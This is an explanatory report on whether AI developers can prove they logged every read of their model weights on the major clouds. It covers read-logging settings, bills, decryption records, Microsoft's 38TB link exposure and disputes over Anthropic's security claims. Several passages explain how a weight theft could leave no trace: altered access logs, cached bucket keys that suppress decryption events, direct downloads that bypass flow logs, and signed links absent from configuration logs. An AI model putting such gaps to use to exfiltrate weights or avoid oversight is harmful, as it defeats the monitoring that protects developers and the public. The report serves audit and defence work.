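Google and Microsoft offer separate records of some of this access. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their content and why. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a customer can approve or reject a support engineer's request to see its data, and the activity log records the request and the decision. Customers have to turn on both services. Lockbox has exceptions, including emergencies and legal demands, so an empty Lockbox history does not prove that nobody at Microsoft accessed the data.

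Amazon relies more on design to prevent staff access. Its newer virtual servers run on the Nitro System, a combination of hardware and software that gives Amazon's staff no way to log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in it. If this is right, there is no routine staff access to log. But Nitro applies to servers, so a developer would need separate assurance about the storage service.

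Amazon makes a similar promise for Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" approach to data security, with exceptions for particular models. The promise appears in guidance about what customers send to and receive from a model, so the company that supplied the model should not assume it also covers the weights.

All of these assurances come from the provider. A log of staff access is useful against a curious or careless employee, and probably against a dishonest one acting alone. It is much weaker evidence if the provider's management wants the weights, because the same company runs the equipment, employs the staff and writes the log.

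### The dispute over Anthropic's weights in partner data centres

In November 2025, critics and employees of Anthropic argued publicly about this possibility. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out its safeguards, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" for models that needed ASL-3 security, including attempts by corporate espionage teams.

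Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment. Claude was available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Microsoft had just begun to offer it, so Habryka inferred that many of these companies' ordinary data centres held copies of the weights. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its espionage team could get physical access to a machine running Claude. The team might alter the access logs, or arrange for a new Claude server to start on a machine of its choosing, and could then extract the weights from the machine's memory.

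Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had camera feeds from these buildings, or physical access logs that it could verify were unaltered. Even with such logs, he argued, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that the provider was telling the truth about where the servers were. He also pointed to an Anthropic paper on running a model without exposing it to the machine's operator. He thought most of the protections in the paper were not standard practice in data centres.

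Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for the three partners. He declined to discuss any particular partnership. Anthropic's ASL-3 report had said that partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logging, protection against insider threats and approval for access. The report did not say whether Anthropic could inspect the partners' logs.

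Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered instead that the policy did not cover this threat. In May 2025 the company had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic (2026) describes this change as a minor revision and says the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Karnofsky also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

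Much of the argument was then about who counts as an insider. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Karnofsky thought this could include people at partner companies. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the commitment instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partners were authorised to access the weights. He had understood the definition to mean people who were, and said he was unsure why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

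Karnofsky later added that he considered the policy to cover attacks by partner employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners. That left a factual disagreement. Habryka maintained that a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access could get the weights out of a typical machine, while Karnofsky thought this would be quite difficult.

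Habryka had the better case on the wording, because the policy introduced its definitions of insiders in a footnote to "internal employees" and dealt with partners' environments in a separate clause. His case that a theft would succeed was weaker, because he had inferred the location of the weights from public lists of regions and did not know how the partners had configured the machines. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

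Neither side produced a record of who had accessed the machines. An outsider therefore can't settle the factual question from the exchange, and couldn't settle it with complete read logs from Anthropic's own buckets either.

Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version in February 2026. Its risk report that month still excluded sophisticated insiders, defined them the same way, and did not specify whether they could include a partner's staff. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept the exclusion. The company also expected its weights to become harder to protect as it added computing capacity at more providers, some with less mature security than others.

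## What other records show about past reads and past settings

Suppose a developer claims that it has logged every read of its weights for the past two years. A reviewer can check the current logging settings, but the settings may have been different last spring. The configuration log and the bill both hold some evidence of past settings. If read logging was off, other records may still contain traces of the reads, though most of these records don't include the reader's name.

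### Finding past changes to read logging

Turning read logging on or off is a configuration change, so the configuration log records it by default. The table lists the main events a reviewer should search for.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone turns read logging on or changes what it covers | PutEventSelectors | SetIamPolicy, with an audit configuration change | diagnosticSettings/write |
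| Someone turns it off | PutEventSelectors, StopLogging or DeleteTrail | SetIamPolicy, with the action REMOVE | diagnosticSettings/delete |
| Someone changes where the records go | UpdateTrail | UpdateSink or DeleteSink | diagnosticSettings/write |

On Amazon, PutEventSelectors replaces a trail's selectors, and the log entry for the call contains the new ones. StopLogging suspends the whole trail but leaves its selectors in place, so a reviewer who looks only at selectors would miss the suspension.

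Google Cloud administrators use SetIamPolicy for every change to permissions, so most SetIamPolicy entries are unrelated to logging. The relevant ones contain a list of changes to the audit configuration. Each change has an action, a service and a log type, and Google Cloud lists each newly exempted principal as a separate change. A reviewer can see when someone exempted the account that loads the weights from logging.

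Elastic, a company that sells log-search software, offers a ready-made alert called *Azure Diagnostic Settings Deleted*, which searches the Azure activity log for successful deletions of diagnostic settings. A reviewer can run the same search over past entries.

With these events, a reviewer can rebuild the settings for each place where the developer kept weights:

1. List the buckets that have held weights. The configuration log shows when someone created or deleted a bucket, so it can reveal buckets that no longer exist.
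2. Look up the current logging settings.
3. Work backwards through the configuration log, undoing each change.
4. Note the periods when read logging did not cover a bucket that held weights.

Suppose a reviewer checks the Amazon bucket example-checkpoints on December 5, 2026, when the 90-day event history reaches back to September 6. The trail is running, and its selectors cover reads from the bucket. The event history contains three relevant entries: PutEventSelectors on October 2, StopLogging on November 10 and StartLogging on November 12. The October entry contains the same selectors the trail has now.

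| Period | Was read logging on? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 6 | Unknown | The event history no longer has these entries |
| September 6 to October 2 | Unknown | The October entry contains the new selectors but not the old ones |
| October 2 to November 10 | Yes | No changes |
| November 10 to 12 | No | Someone stopped the trail |
| November 12 to December 5 | Yes | No changes |

The reviewer can confirm that read logging was on for 62 of the 90 days. For another 26 days, whether it was on depends on selectors that someone has since overwritten. Google's entries are more informative because the action, ADD or REMOVE, shows the setting both before and after the change.

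The reviewer also has to search in the right place. On AWS, changes to an organisation trail appear in the account that manages the trail, and changes to an ordinary trail appear in the Region where it was created. On Google Cloud, the organisation, each folder and each project has its own log. If an administrator turned off logging for the whole organisation, the change would not appear in the log of the project that holds the weights.

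Coverage can also change on Azure without anyone editing a diagnostic setting. Microsoft may update the categories in a category group, and every setting that uses the group then changes what it collects. If an engineer deletes a storage account but leaves its diagnostic setting behind, Azure may apply the old setting to a new account with the same name. The new account could then have read logging with no recent record of anyone turning it on.

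### Why a clean 90-day history says nothing about day 91

If read logging is on today and the configuration log contains no changes to it from the past 90 days, then it was on for all 90 days, but it may have been off before then.

One developer might have turned on read logging two years ago, and another 91 days ago, shortly after a thief copied its weights. Neither developer's event history would show a change to read logging, so a reviewer who relied on the event histories alone could not tell which developer had two years of read records and which had three months.

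Amazon keeps one older record, the times when each trail last started and last stopped logging. These times can show that a trail has been running for two years, but it may not have recorded reads for all of that time, because someone could have changed its selectors.

To go back further, the developer needs its own archive of the configuration log, from a trail on Amazon or an export on Azure.

Google's configuration log, the Admin Activity log, goes back 400 days, which would cover most training runs in full. On December 5, 2026, it reaches back to October 31, 2025. For earlier changes, a reviewer would need exported copies, which may lack the most important details. Permiso's *Mind the Gap* describes a test in which the security company turned off audit logging for every service in a Google organisation. The entry for this change included the action REMOVE and the log types when viewed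 in Google's own log viewer, but those fields were empty in the exported copy.

Without those fields, an entry for turning logging off looks the same as an entry for turning it on. Permiso found that the loss was inconsistent, since another SetIamPolicy entry, for a change to someone's role, reached the same analytics platform intact. A reviewer should use Google's own log where it still has the entries, because an older archive may not show whether read logging was on.

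A developer could avoid most of this work by saving a dated copy of its logging settings every day where the engineers who manage logging cannot edit it. The copies would miss a change made and reversed between two of them, but the reviewer could still find it in the configuration log by checking in time.

### What the bill shows about past logging

AWS bills are a useful check on the settings timeline because the company's finance staff usually keep them for years. The charge for data events that trails deliver appears under the usage type DataEventsRecorded, with a prefix for the Region.

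A reviewer can see the charges in Cost Explorer, Amazon's tool for analysing spending, by choosing a date range, filtering for CloudTrail and grouping by usage type. The monthly bill also lists them by Region. According to AWS's *Why did my CloudTrail cost and usage increase unexpectedly?*, the DataEventsRecorded line appears only if a trail in the Region has active data events.

If the line is missing from the March bill, no trail delivered read records from that Region in March. This is strong evidence against any claim that relies on trails to show that the read records for March are complete. Amazon produces the bill, so an engineer who wanted to hide a lapse in logging could not edit it.

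The line's presence is much weaker evidence. The charge covers data events of every kind, so it may come entirely from writes or from a service other than S3. It also does not show which buckets the trail covered. AWS lets customers tag trails but does not let them split the bill by those tags, so a reviewer cannot separate the charge for the trail that covers the weights from that for another trail in the same Region.

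The count of events can still show that a log is incomplete. Amazon's S3 usage reports give the number of requests for each bucket, including requests to fetch objects. Suppose they show 131 million fetches from the weights bucket in March, or about a thousand full reads of the 1 TiB checkpoint. If the bill for the same Region lists only 60 million data events, no trail recorded at least 71 million of those fetches. A larger number on the bill would not prove that the log was complete, because the extra events might have come from other buckets or from a second trail recording the same requests.

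A missing billing line also does not rule out read logging through CloudWatch, which AWS bills separately, or through CloudTrail Lake. Lake has its own usage types, which combine data and management events, so a Lake charge does not show whether Lake received any read records.

Google's and Microsoft's bills are less useful for this purpose. Google's charge covers all the logs a project stores, including those from the developer's own software, and a small developer may stay within the free allowance. On Azure, a workspace may receive logs from hundreds of resources besides the storage account.

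### Decryption records

If the bill and the settings timeline show that read logging was off, an investigator can look for indirect traces of the reads. The best of these are records of encryption key use. Cloud providers encrypt stored objects, and the storage service has to decrypt an object before sending it to a reader. If the customer manages the key through the provider's key service, that service may record each use of the key.

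When a program fetches an object encrypted with a key from KMS, Amazon's key service, S3 sends KMS a request on the reader's behalf to decrypt the object's data key. AWS treats this request as a management event and logs it by default, but does not log the fetch itself by default.

In the running example, one request for the checkpoint might leave the record below. It follows the format of a sample that AWS publishes, with fictional values and some fields omitted.

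```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-09-15T14:02:11Z",
  "eventSource": "kms.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "Decrypt",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/ModelTesting/loader-17"
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "AWS Internal",
  "requestParameters": {
    "encryptionContext": {
      "aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints/run-12/step-90000/model-00003.safetensors"
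    }
  },
  "eventCategory": "Management"
}
```

The KMS record contains the role, the time and the full name of the object, which is most of what a read record would contain. It lacks the reader's network address, because S3 sent the request to KMS, and the number of bytes. It also does not prove that anyone downloaded the file, since S3 uses the key in the same way when a program finishes uploading a large file in parts.

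A developer with this kind of encryption might therefore have a good record of reads even if it never turned on read logging. If someone from another company's account used the key, AWS would log the use in both accounts, so the developer would have its own copy of the record.

But many buckets will have no KMS records of reads. Since January 2023, AWS has by default encrypted every new object with keys that S3 manages, and reads of those objects don't appear in the customer's KMS records. The reads are recorded there only if the developer chose a KMS key before saving the weights.

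Many customers that do use KMS keys also use S3 Bucket Keys, which remove most of the KMS records. S3 gets one key from KMS for the whole bucket and reuses it for a limited time, instead of calling KMS for every request. Without a bucket key, one full read of the 1 TiB checkpoint would produce about 131,072 Decrypt events. Amazon charges for KMS requests, and bucket keys can cut that cost by up to 99%, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*.

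Bucket keys greatly reduce the number of records, and the remaining ones contain the bucket's name instead of the object's, so an investigator cannot tell whether the reader requested the weights or a small text file beside them. AWS still fetches a bucket key at least once for each requester so that the log captures the requester's access. Different roles count as different requesters, but sessions of the same role can share a bucket key.

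If a thief uses a stolen credential for the serving role while servers are loading the model, S3 may already hold a bucket key for that role, and the thief's reads would then add no Decrypt event. If the thief instead uses the testing team's role, which rarely reads from this bucket, KMS should record at least one request under that role. The investigator would then know that the role had used the bucket at about that time, but not what it read or how much.

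The developer may also have left the records out of its trail to keep its log files small. According to AWS's *Logging management events*, Encrypt, Decrypt and GenerateDataKey make up more than 99% of KMS events, and customers can exclude all KMS events from a trail. A trail that records only writes also leaves out decryption, because Amazon classes it as a read. In both cases, the event history should still have the last 90 days of these events. The exclusion appears in the log as a PutEventSelectors event, but turning it off does not recover the records that the trail missed.

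Neither Google nor Microsoft logs decryption by default. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* lists Decrypt under DATA_READ, the audit log type that also covers reads of stored objects. Microsoft records changes to a key vault automatically, but records use of the keys only if the customer creates a diagnostic setting for the vault.

Even if those logs were on, they would probably not show who read the weights. On both clouds, the storage service uses the customer's key under its own identity, not the reader's. Azure also does not need to contact the vault for each read.

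### Request counts, metrics and network logs

Providers count requests and bytes because they charge for them. Amazon's usage reports for S3 can break the counts down by bucket and by hour, and can separate data sent to the internet from data that stayed within Amazon's network. The reports don't include the names of readers or objects.

Storage metrics are similar counts that customers use to monitor performance. Azure and Google collect request and byte counts automatically. Amazon automatically measures how much a bucket holds but charges extra for request metrics. Azure also breaks requests down by how they were authorised, so an investigator can see how many used a shared access signature, the signed link described earlier. Azure keeps these figures for 93 days by default, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

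Counts are most useful for showing that a theft did not happen. If a bucket holds a 1 TiB checkpoint and sent out only 200 GiB in a month, nobody downloaded the whole checkpoint from it that month. An investigator would still need to rule out copies to another bucket, because the storage service makes those itself and may not count them as data sent out.

For a bucket in daily use, the counts are much less useful, because one extra download barely changes the day's total. An archive of old checkpoints is easier to check. If nobody had a reason to open the archive and a terabyte was downloaded from it one Sunday night, the investigator would know roughly when the theft took place and could search other records for that hour.

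Network flow logs record connections between machines. A typical entry has the two network addresses, the start and end times, and the number of bytes. All three providers leave these logs off by default. An entry might show that a server received a terabyte from Amazon's storage service, but it would not show which bucket the data came from, because many customers' buckets share the same addresses.

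Flow logs also cover only the customer's own network. If an employee copies the weights to a server there and then sends them to an outside address, both transfers should appear. But if a thief uses a stolen credential to download the weights directly from storage to a rented machine elsewhere, the data never crosses the customer's network, so the flow logs will have no entry for it.

The table compares these traces with what an investigator would want to know.

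| Trace | Available by default? | Reader | Object | Time | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon decryption records, no bucket key | Yes, if the customer chose a KMS key | Role and session | Yes | To the second | Number of requests, no bytes |
| Amazon decryption records, with a bucket key | Yes, if the customer chose a KMS key | Role | Bucket only | Approximate | No |
| Google and Azure key-use records | No | Probably only the storage service | Unlikely | Time the key was used | No |
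| Amazon usage reports | Yes | No | Bucket only | To the hour | Requests and bytes |
| Storage metrics | Azure and Google; at Amazon, request metrics cost extra | No | Bucket or storage account | Within minutes | Requests and bytes |
| Network flow logs | No | Network address | No | Within minutes | Bytes |

Only Amazon's decryption records for buckets that don't use a bucket key come close to replacing a read log. A developer would be unwise to count on having them, because a bucket key saves more money the busier the bucket is.

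### The 38 terabytes that Microsoft's researchers exposed

An exposure at Microsoft shows how little the default records can help when someone leaves storage open for years. In July 2020, Microsoft AI researchers posted a link to an Azure storage account on a public GitHub page so that readers could download open-source image-recognition models. In June 2023, the security company Wiz found that the link opened the entire account, including 38 terabytes of private data.

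The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. The link also let anyone who had it delete or overwrite files. It was due to expire in October 2021, but the day after it expired, someone at Microsoft extended it to 2051.

A settings timeline would not have revealed this access. The link was a shared access signature for the whole account, which the user's browser creates by signing it with the account's key. Wiz explained that Azure does not treat the signing as an event, so the configuration log has no entry for the new link and the storage account still appears private. Administrators have no list of these links.

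Wiz reported the link on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) said the exposed data belonged to two former employees, no customer data was exposed, and no other internal services were at risk. It attributed the problem to the researcher's mistake rather than a flaw in Azure. It also said its scanner had previously found the link, but the finding had been wrongly marked as a false positive.

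Microsoft could establish that the account held no customer data by examining the files, without any read records, but that would not show whether a stranger had taken the passwords or messages. Neither company said whether read logging was on for the account, or whether anyone besides Wiz had opened the private files. The public reports therefore do not show how much Microsoft could find out about earlier readers.

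If the account had Azure's default settings, Microsoft could have learned very little about past reads. The link was public for 1,069 days, but the metrics covered only the last 93. At the start of its investigation, Microsoft would therefore have had request counts only from late March 2023 onwards, or about 9% of the exposure. By August 16, when the investigation finished, the metrics would have reached back only to mid-May unless someone had saved them at the start.

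The surviving counts would also have been hard to interpret. Anyone who downloaded the public models used the same link, so requests with a shared access signature were normal for this account. A low total could have ruled out a copy of all 38 terabytes, but not a copy of a password file, which may be only a few kilobytes.

Read logs would have let Microsoft set aside downloads of the public models and look for anyone who had opened the backups. The logs would have shown which files those people took and from which addresses, though not their names. After the incident, Microsoft advised customers to turn on storage logs to track how requests are authorised, and to set shared links to expire within an hour.

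## What developers say about logging weight access and what standards ask

AI developers say much more publicly about restricting access to their weights than about logging it. No leading developer appears to have claimed that it recorded every read of its weights over a stated period. The closest statement is a goal that Anthropic has set for January 2027. Most security standards also call for less than a complete record of reads, though one widely used set of cloud checklists explicitly includes read logging.

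### What "access is logged" can mean

A developer might describe its records in any of these ways, from weakest to strongest:

1. It monitors access to its weights.
2. It logs access to its weights.
3. It logs all access to its weights.
4. It recorded every read of its weights between two dates, which is the completeness claim.

The weaker wordings are hard to test because "access" can mean permission to read a file or the act of reading it. In the running example, a developer with only the configuration log has a record of Monday's grant of permission but not of Tuesday's download. If "access" means permission, that developer could truthfully say that it logs all access to its weights without changing any default settings.

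"Monitored" can also mean that someone checks a sample. Anthropic runs automated monitors over its own internal use of AI, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists how much each one covers. One monitor checks every item in its category, another checks 0.2% of a different category, and the lowest rate is 0.02%. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

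A reader can use those rates to work out what the monitoring would probably miss. The same post lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's weights, including "centralized monitoring with anomaly detection", but gives no comparable rate for reads of the weights.

### Anthropic's statements

Anthropic has published more about logging access to model weights than its competitors. In October 2024, it described safeguards it planned for its more capable models, and called the descriptions non-binding. It intended to monitor access to model weights by hand, with recurring automated checks, and to build automated detection across "all major log sources". It did not list those sources, and a developer could reasonably count its login system as major but the read log of an old checkpoint bucket as minor.

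The same plan included honeypots (decoys that no legitimate user has a reason to touch), such as fake model weights. A decoy file in a bucket is useful only if reads of it are recorded. A developer that uses such files therefore needs read logging for at least the buckets that hold them, but not necessarily for the buckets that hold the real weights.

By May 2025, Anthropic was describing the plan as current practice. It wrote in its ASL-3 report that "monitoring access to critical assets including model weights is a key task", and described central logging of security events, with automated analysis and alerts. The monitoring it describes may well involve read records. But a download by a role that is allowed to download is not obviously a "security event", so it is unclear from the report whether the central log contains ordinary reads.

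An Anthropic employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for temporary access. The resulting record of approvals can include the reason for the access, which an ordinary read record lacks, but it doesn't show what the employee then read. Anthropic described the rule as applying to employees, so servers that load the weights automatically would presumably need some other arrangement.

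Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. It did not say how many exceptions or bypasses there were or whether any affected monitoring.

The strongest wording is in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. It includes a plan to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI-development activities". AI systems would search these logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, including other AI systems. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the goals behind the policy, Anthropic gives January 1, 2027 as the target date for this plan and lists theft of its models among the reasons for it.

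If reading the weights counts as a critical activity, a developer that met this goal could say that it logs all access. But Anthropic does not define the term in either document, and the goal covers "internal AI development". That clearly includes a researcher downloading a checkpoint to continue training, but it may not include a server in a partner's data centre that loads the finished model to answer customers, even though the server ends up with a complete copy.

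The goal also applies only to future logging, so it would not give Anthropic records of reads that it had failed to log in 2025. The company calls its roadmap goals public targets rather than hard commitments. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for one security project from May to September because it had decided to put the staff on other security work first.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* makes a narrower claim, that nobody accessed any weights in an incident in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that normally lets its holder send text to a model and receive answers, but not fetch the model's files. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to models including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released generally. Anthropic could have ruled out access to the weights from what the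 key allowed, even without a complete read log.

### What the other developers say

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have mostly made claims about how well they protect their weights. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compared their statements from the summer of 2025, when each company had begun to say that its best models might help people make biological weapons. A thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, so each company needed to argue that extremists could not steal its weights.

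OpenAI said that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Google DeepMind said that it had implemented SL2, the second of five security levels that RAND defined for model weights. xAI said that its security was good enough to keep "critical model information from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". A company could make any of these claims whether or not it logged reads, although xAI's would be harder to defend if the company had no way to notice a theft.

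OpenAI had been more specific in 2024, when it described approval by more than one person for access to storage accounts containing model weights. This description also concerns permissions.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found measures to secure weights in 11 of the 12 safety frameworks it compared, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The exception was the framework from Naver, a South Korean company. METR counts any security measures meant to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights, so a framework can be among the 11 without mentioning logs. A later edition covers newer versions of several frameworks but defines the measure in the same way.

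The table sorts the statements by what they commit the developer to.

| Developer and date | Statement | Strength | Does it name reads, copies, a period or a log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor could not steal critical model information | No claim about records | No |
| Google DeepMind, August 2025 | It has implemented SL2 | No claim about records | No |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | It has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | No claim about records | No |
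| OpenAI, 2024 | More than one person approves access, which expires | Access is restricted | No |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It plans to monitor access to weights | Access is monitored (plan) | "All major log sources", not listed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Monitoring access to weights is "a key task" | Access is monitored | A central log of security events |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Partners that host its models must have audit logging | Logging of unspecified events | No |
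| Anthropic, October 2026 | It aims to keep records of all critical AI development activities | All access is logged, if reads count (goal) | Central records, due January 1, 2027 |

The last column matters because the completeness claim depends on its six premises. None of these statements specifies the buckets, the start date and the type of log, which a reviewer could check against the configuration log and the bill.

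### What the EU's code asks

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code's safety and security chapter into a sample policy for an imaginary developer. In the August 2025 version, the measures for protecting unreleased weights include encryption, protection against insiders and "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights". METR cautions that the sample may not fully match the code.

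Whether configuration logging alone could satisfy that wording depends on the meaning of "access". A developer that reviewed every grant of permission might argue that it monitors internal access. The more natural reading is that someone should be able to notice when an employee uses the weights. On that reading, a developer without read records or some equivalent would leave all ordinary downloads unmonitored. Even then, the developer would only need to limit unmonitored access. A company that logs reads on its main buckets but not on a few scratch buckets could plausibly comply, but it could not make the completeness claim.

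METR's sample policy also exempts a model from these protections if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open models such as Kimi K3 improve, the exemption covers more of a developer's older models, and the developer could stop logging reads of those without breaching the policy.

A main requirement of a California law, as Anthropic summarises it, is that developers publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's framework covers how it protects its weights. The requirement does not by itself oblige a developer to keep any particular log, so a developer that logged only configuration changes could meet it by describing its practices accurately.

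### What RAND's security levels ask

RAND defined its five levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders but not nation-states. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 before AI can automate the work of large research teams.

A level defined this way does not require a particular log. A developer could in principle reach SL3 by making theft so difficult that the developer had little need to examine past reads. Configuration logging alone would still be a poor basis for claiming SL3, because the level covers theft by insiders, who may already have permission to download a checkpoint and so would not need to change the configuration.

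RAND also recommended in 2024 that developers gather all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls. This would help with the completeness claim, since fewer places would need read logging. But the recommendation does not require a record of every read, because a system can be monitored in other ways, such as by measuring its outgoing traffic.

Opinions differ on which security level the developers have reached. attacksurfaceai puts leading AI companies at about SL3. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible. The two assessments could both be right if security improved between them. A company's level indicates little about its logging, so a reviewer could not infer from it whether the company records reads.

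### What the CIS benchmarks ask

The clearest requirement comes from ordinary cloud security. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes benchmarks, which are checklists of recommended settings for each large cloud. Its AWS benchmark recommends object-level logging of read events for S3 buckets and, in a separate item, of write events. A developer that keeps only the configuration log would fail both items.

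The Google Cloud checklist item that Steampipe reproduces is likewise to log reads and writes of data and exempt no users. Editions of the Azure benchmark have included an item for logging read, write and delete requests to blob storage. Following the checklists therefore means changing the default on all three clouds.

CIS puts the AWS recommendation in its stricter tier, for organisations that consider security especially important. A company that follows only the basic tier can truthfully say it follows the CIS benchmark while leaving read logging off. A reviewer should ask which tier the company used and whether it met every item.

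A claim to have passed the read-logging item is still weaker than the completeness claim. A benchmark scan examines settings on the day someone runs it. It would not show whether the developer had turned the trail on a week earlier, whether log entries were missing, or whether servers held unlogged copies. But a claim to have passed would be much easier to check than "access is monitored", because another person could repeat the scan.

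### The argument over how much to disclose

Stein-Perlman mainly complains that companies make security claims without supporting them. He wrote that OpenAI said nothing substantive about its security and did not specify which attackers it thought it could stop. He considered xAI's claim very implausible, noting that even Google does not claim to be that secure. On the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot. He thinks developers should prepare to show that their security is at least relatively good.

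The dispute over Anthropic's weights in partner data centres centred on the same problem. In the comments on *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka told Anthropic's Jason Clinton that he remained sceptical "given just your word". But he accepted that there is a real trade-off between providing verifiable information and helping attackers, and said he would not press for details of the protections.

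Anthropic gives similar reasons for withholding detail. It redacts parts of its roadmap partly to protect its intellectual property and to avoid "giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allows redactions for legal obligations, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and says it will aim to explain it briefly. In the August 2026 report, it redacted caveats on six of its ten weight-security controls without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether the monitoring is among them.

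Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, raised a different objection during the dispute. He had come to think that the policy then in force was too specific, because nobody could be confident in advance which measures would reduce risk most. This is a sensible reason not to commit to a particular design years ahead, but a weaker reason to be vague about the past, since a company can report whether read logging was on last year without predicting anything.

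Security is a strong reason for developers to withhold some details of their logging. A list of buckets without read logging, or the number of bytes that triggers an alarm, could help a thief avoid detection. Security is a weaker reason to withhold the fact that read logging is on. Cloud providers already publish what their read records contain, so a thief who learned that a developer keeps these records would learn mainly that a theft would leave evidence.

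A developer with gaps in its logging has more reason to stay silent about it than a developer without gaps, at least until it fixes them. But a company with complete records may also stay silent out of caution, so an outsider can't tell from its silence whether it has gaps. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. If he is right, carefully comparing phrases like "all critical activities" can show only what a company has avoided promising.

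A company can also publish a false claim about its own systems in good faith. For 11 months, until April 2026, Anthropic failed to notice that traffic from its human feedback vendors ran without the classifiers meant to block dangerous biological content. About 50,000 people had exchanged some 133 million messages with its models through this route. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged.

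Anthropic could partly make up for that gap because it had kept transcripts. It ran a new classifier over them and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A developer that discovered an 11-month gap in its read logging would usually have no comparable record to review.

### What outside reviewers have examined

No outside reviewer appears to have published findings from a developer's weight-access logs. Several have looked at related matters, mostly at Anthropic.

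The ASL-3 report mentions that third-party audits of the safeguards' original design produced important suggestions for improvement, but Anthropic did not publish the suggestions in the report. Anthropic also holds certifications including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, so it could cover read logging of the weights, but only if the company's description of its controls included that logging. The certificate alone doesn't show whether the description included it.

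A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Anthropic left certain weaknesses out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and future AI training data. The exercise was about the behaviour of AI agents, but it is a good model for a test of read logging, in which a tester would fetch weights in various ways and check which reads left a record.

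METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an earlier review, for which METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on evidence the public could not see. The section it reviewed was about the automation of research, but an outsider could examine logging in the same way without revealing which buckets hold the weights.

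Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of any risk report that covers a model above the policy's threshold for automating AI research and has redactions that matter to the assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the reviewers, can request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. In a full review, the reviewers would see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They would have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions were reasonable.

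That process would improve on the public report, but the reviewers may still not see the logs. They receive a written report and may ask questions, but checking the completeness claim requires the selectors, the configuration log and a list of every bucket. Anthropic also chooses reviewers for their experience with tests of dangerous AI capabilities, so they may not know that a missing slash can exclude a bucket from a trail.

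Anthropic's own employees are a further check. The company shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them and has a process for anonymous complaints. An engineer who manages the storage could recognise a false statement about logging much faster than any outsider, but only if the report described the logging in enough detail to check.

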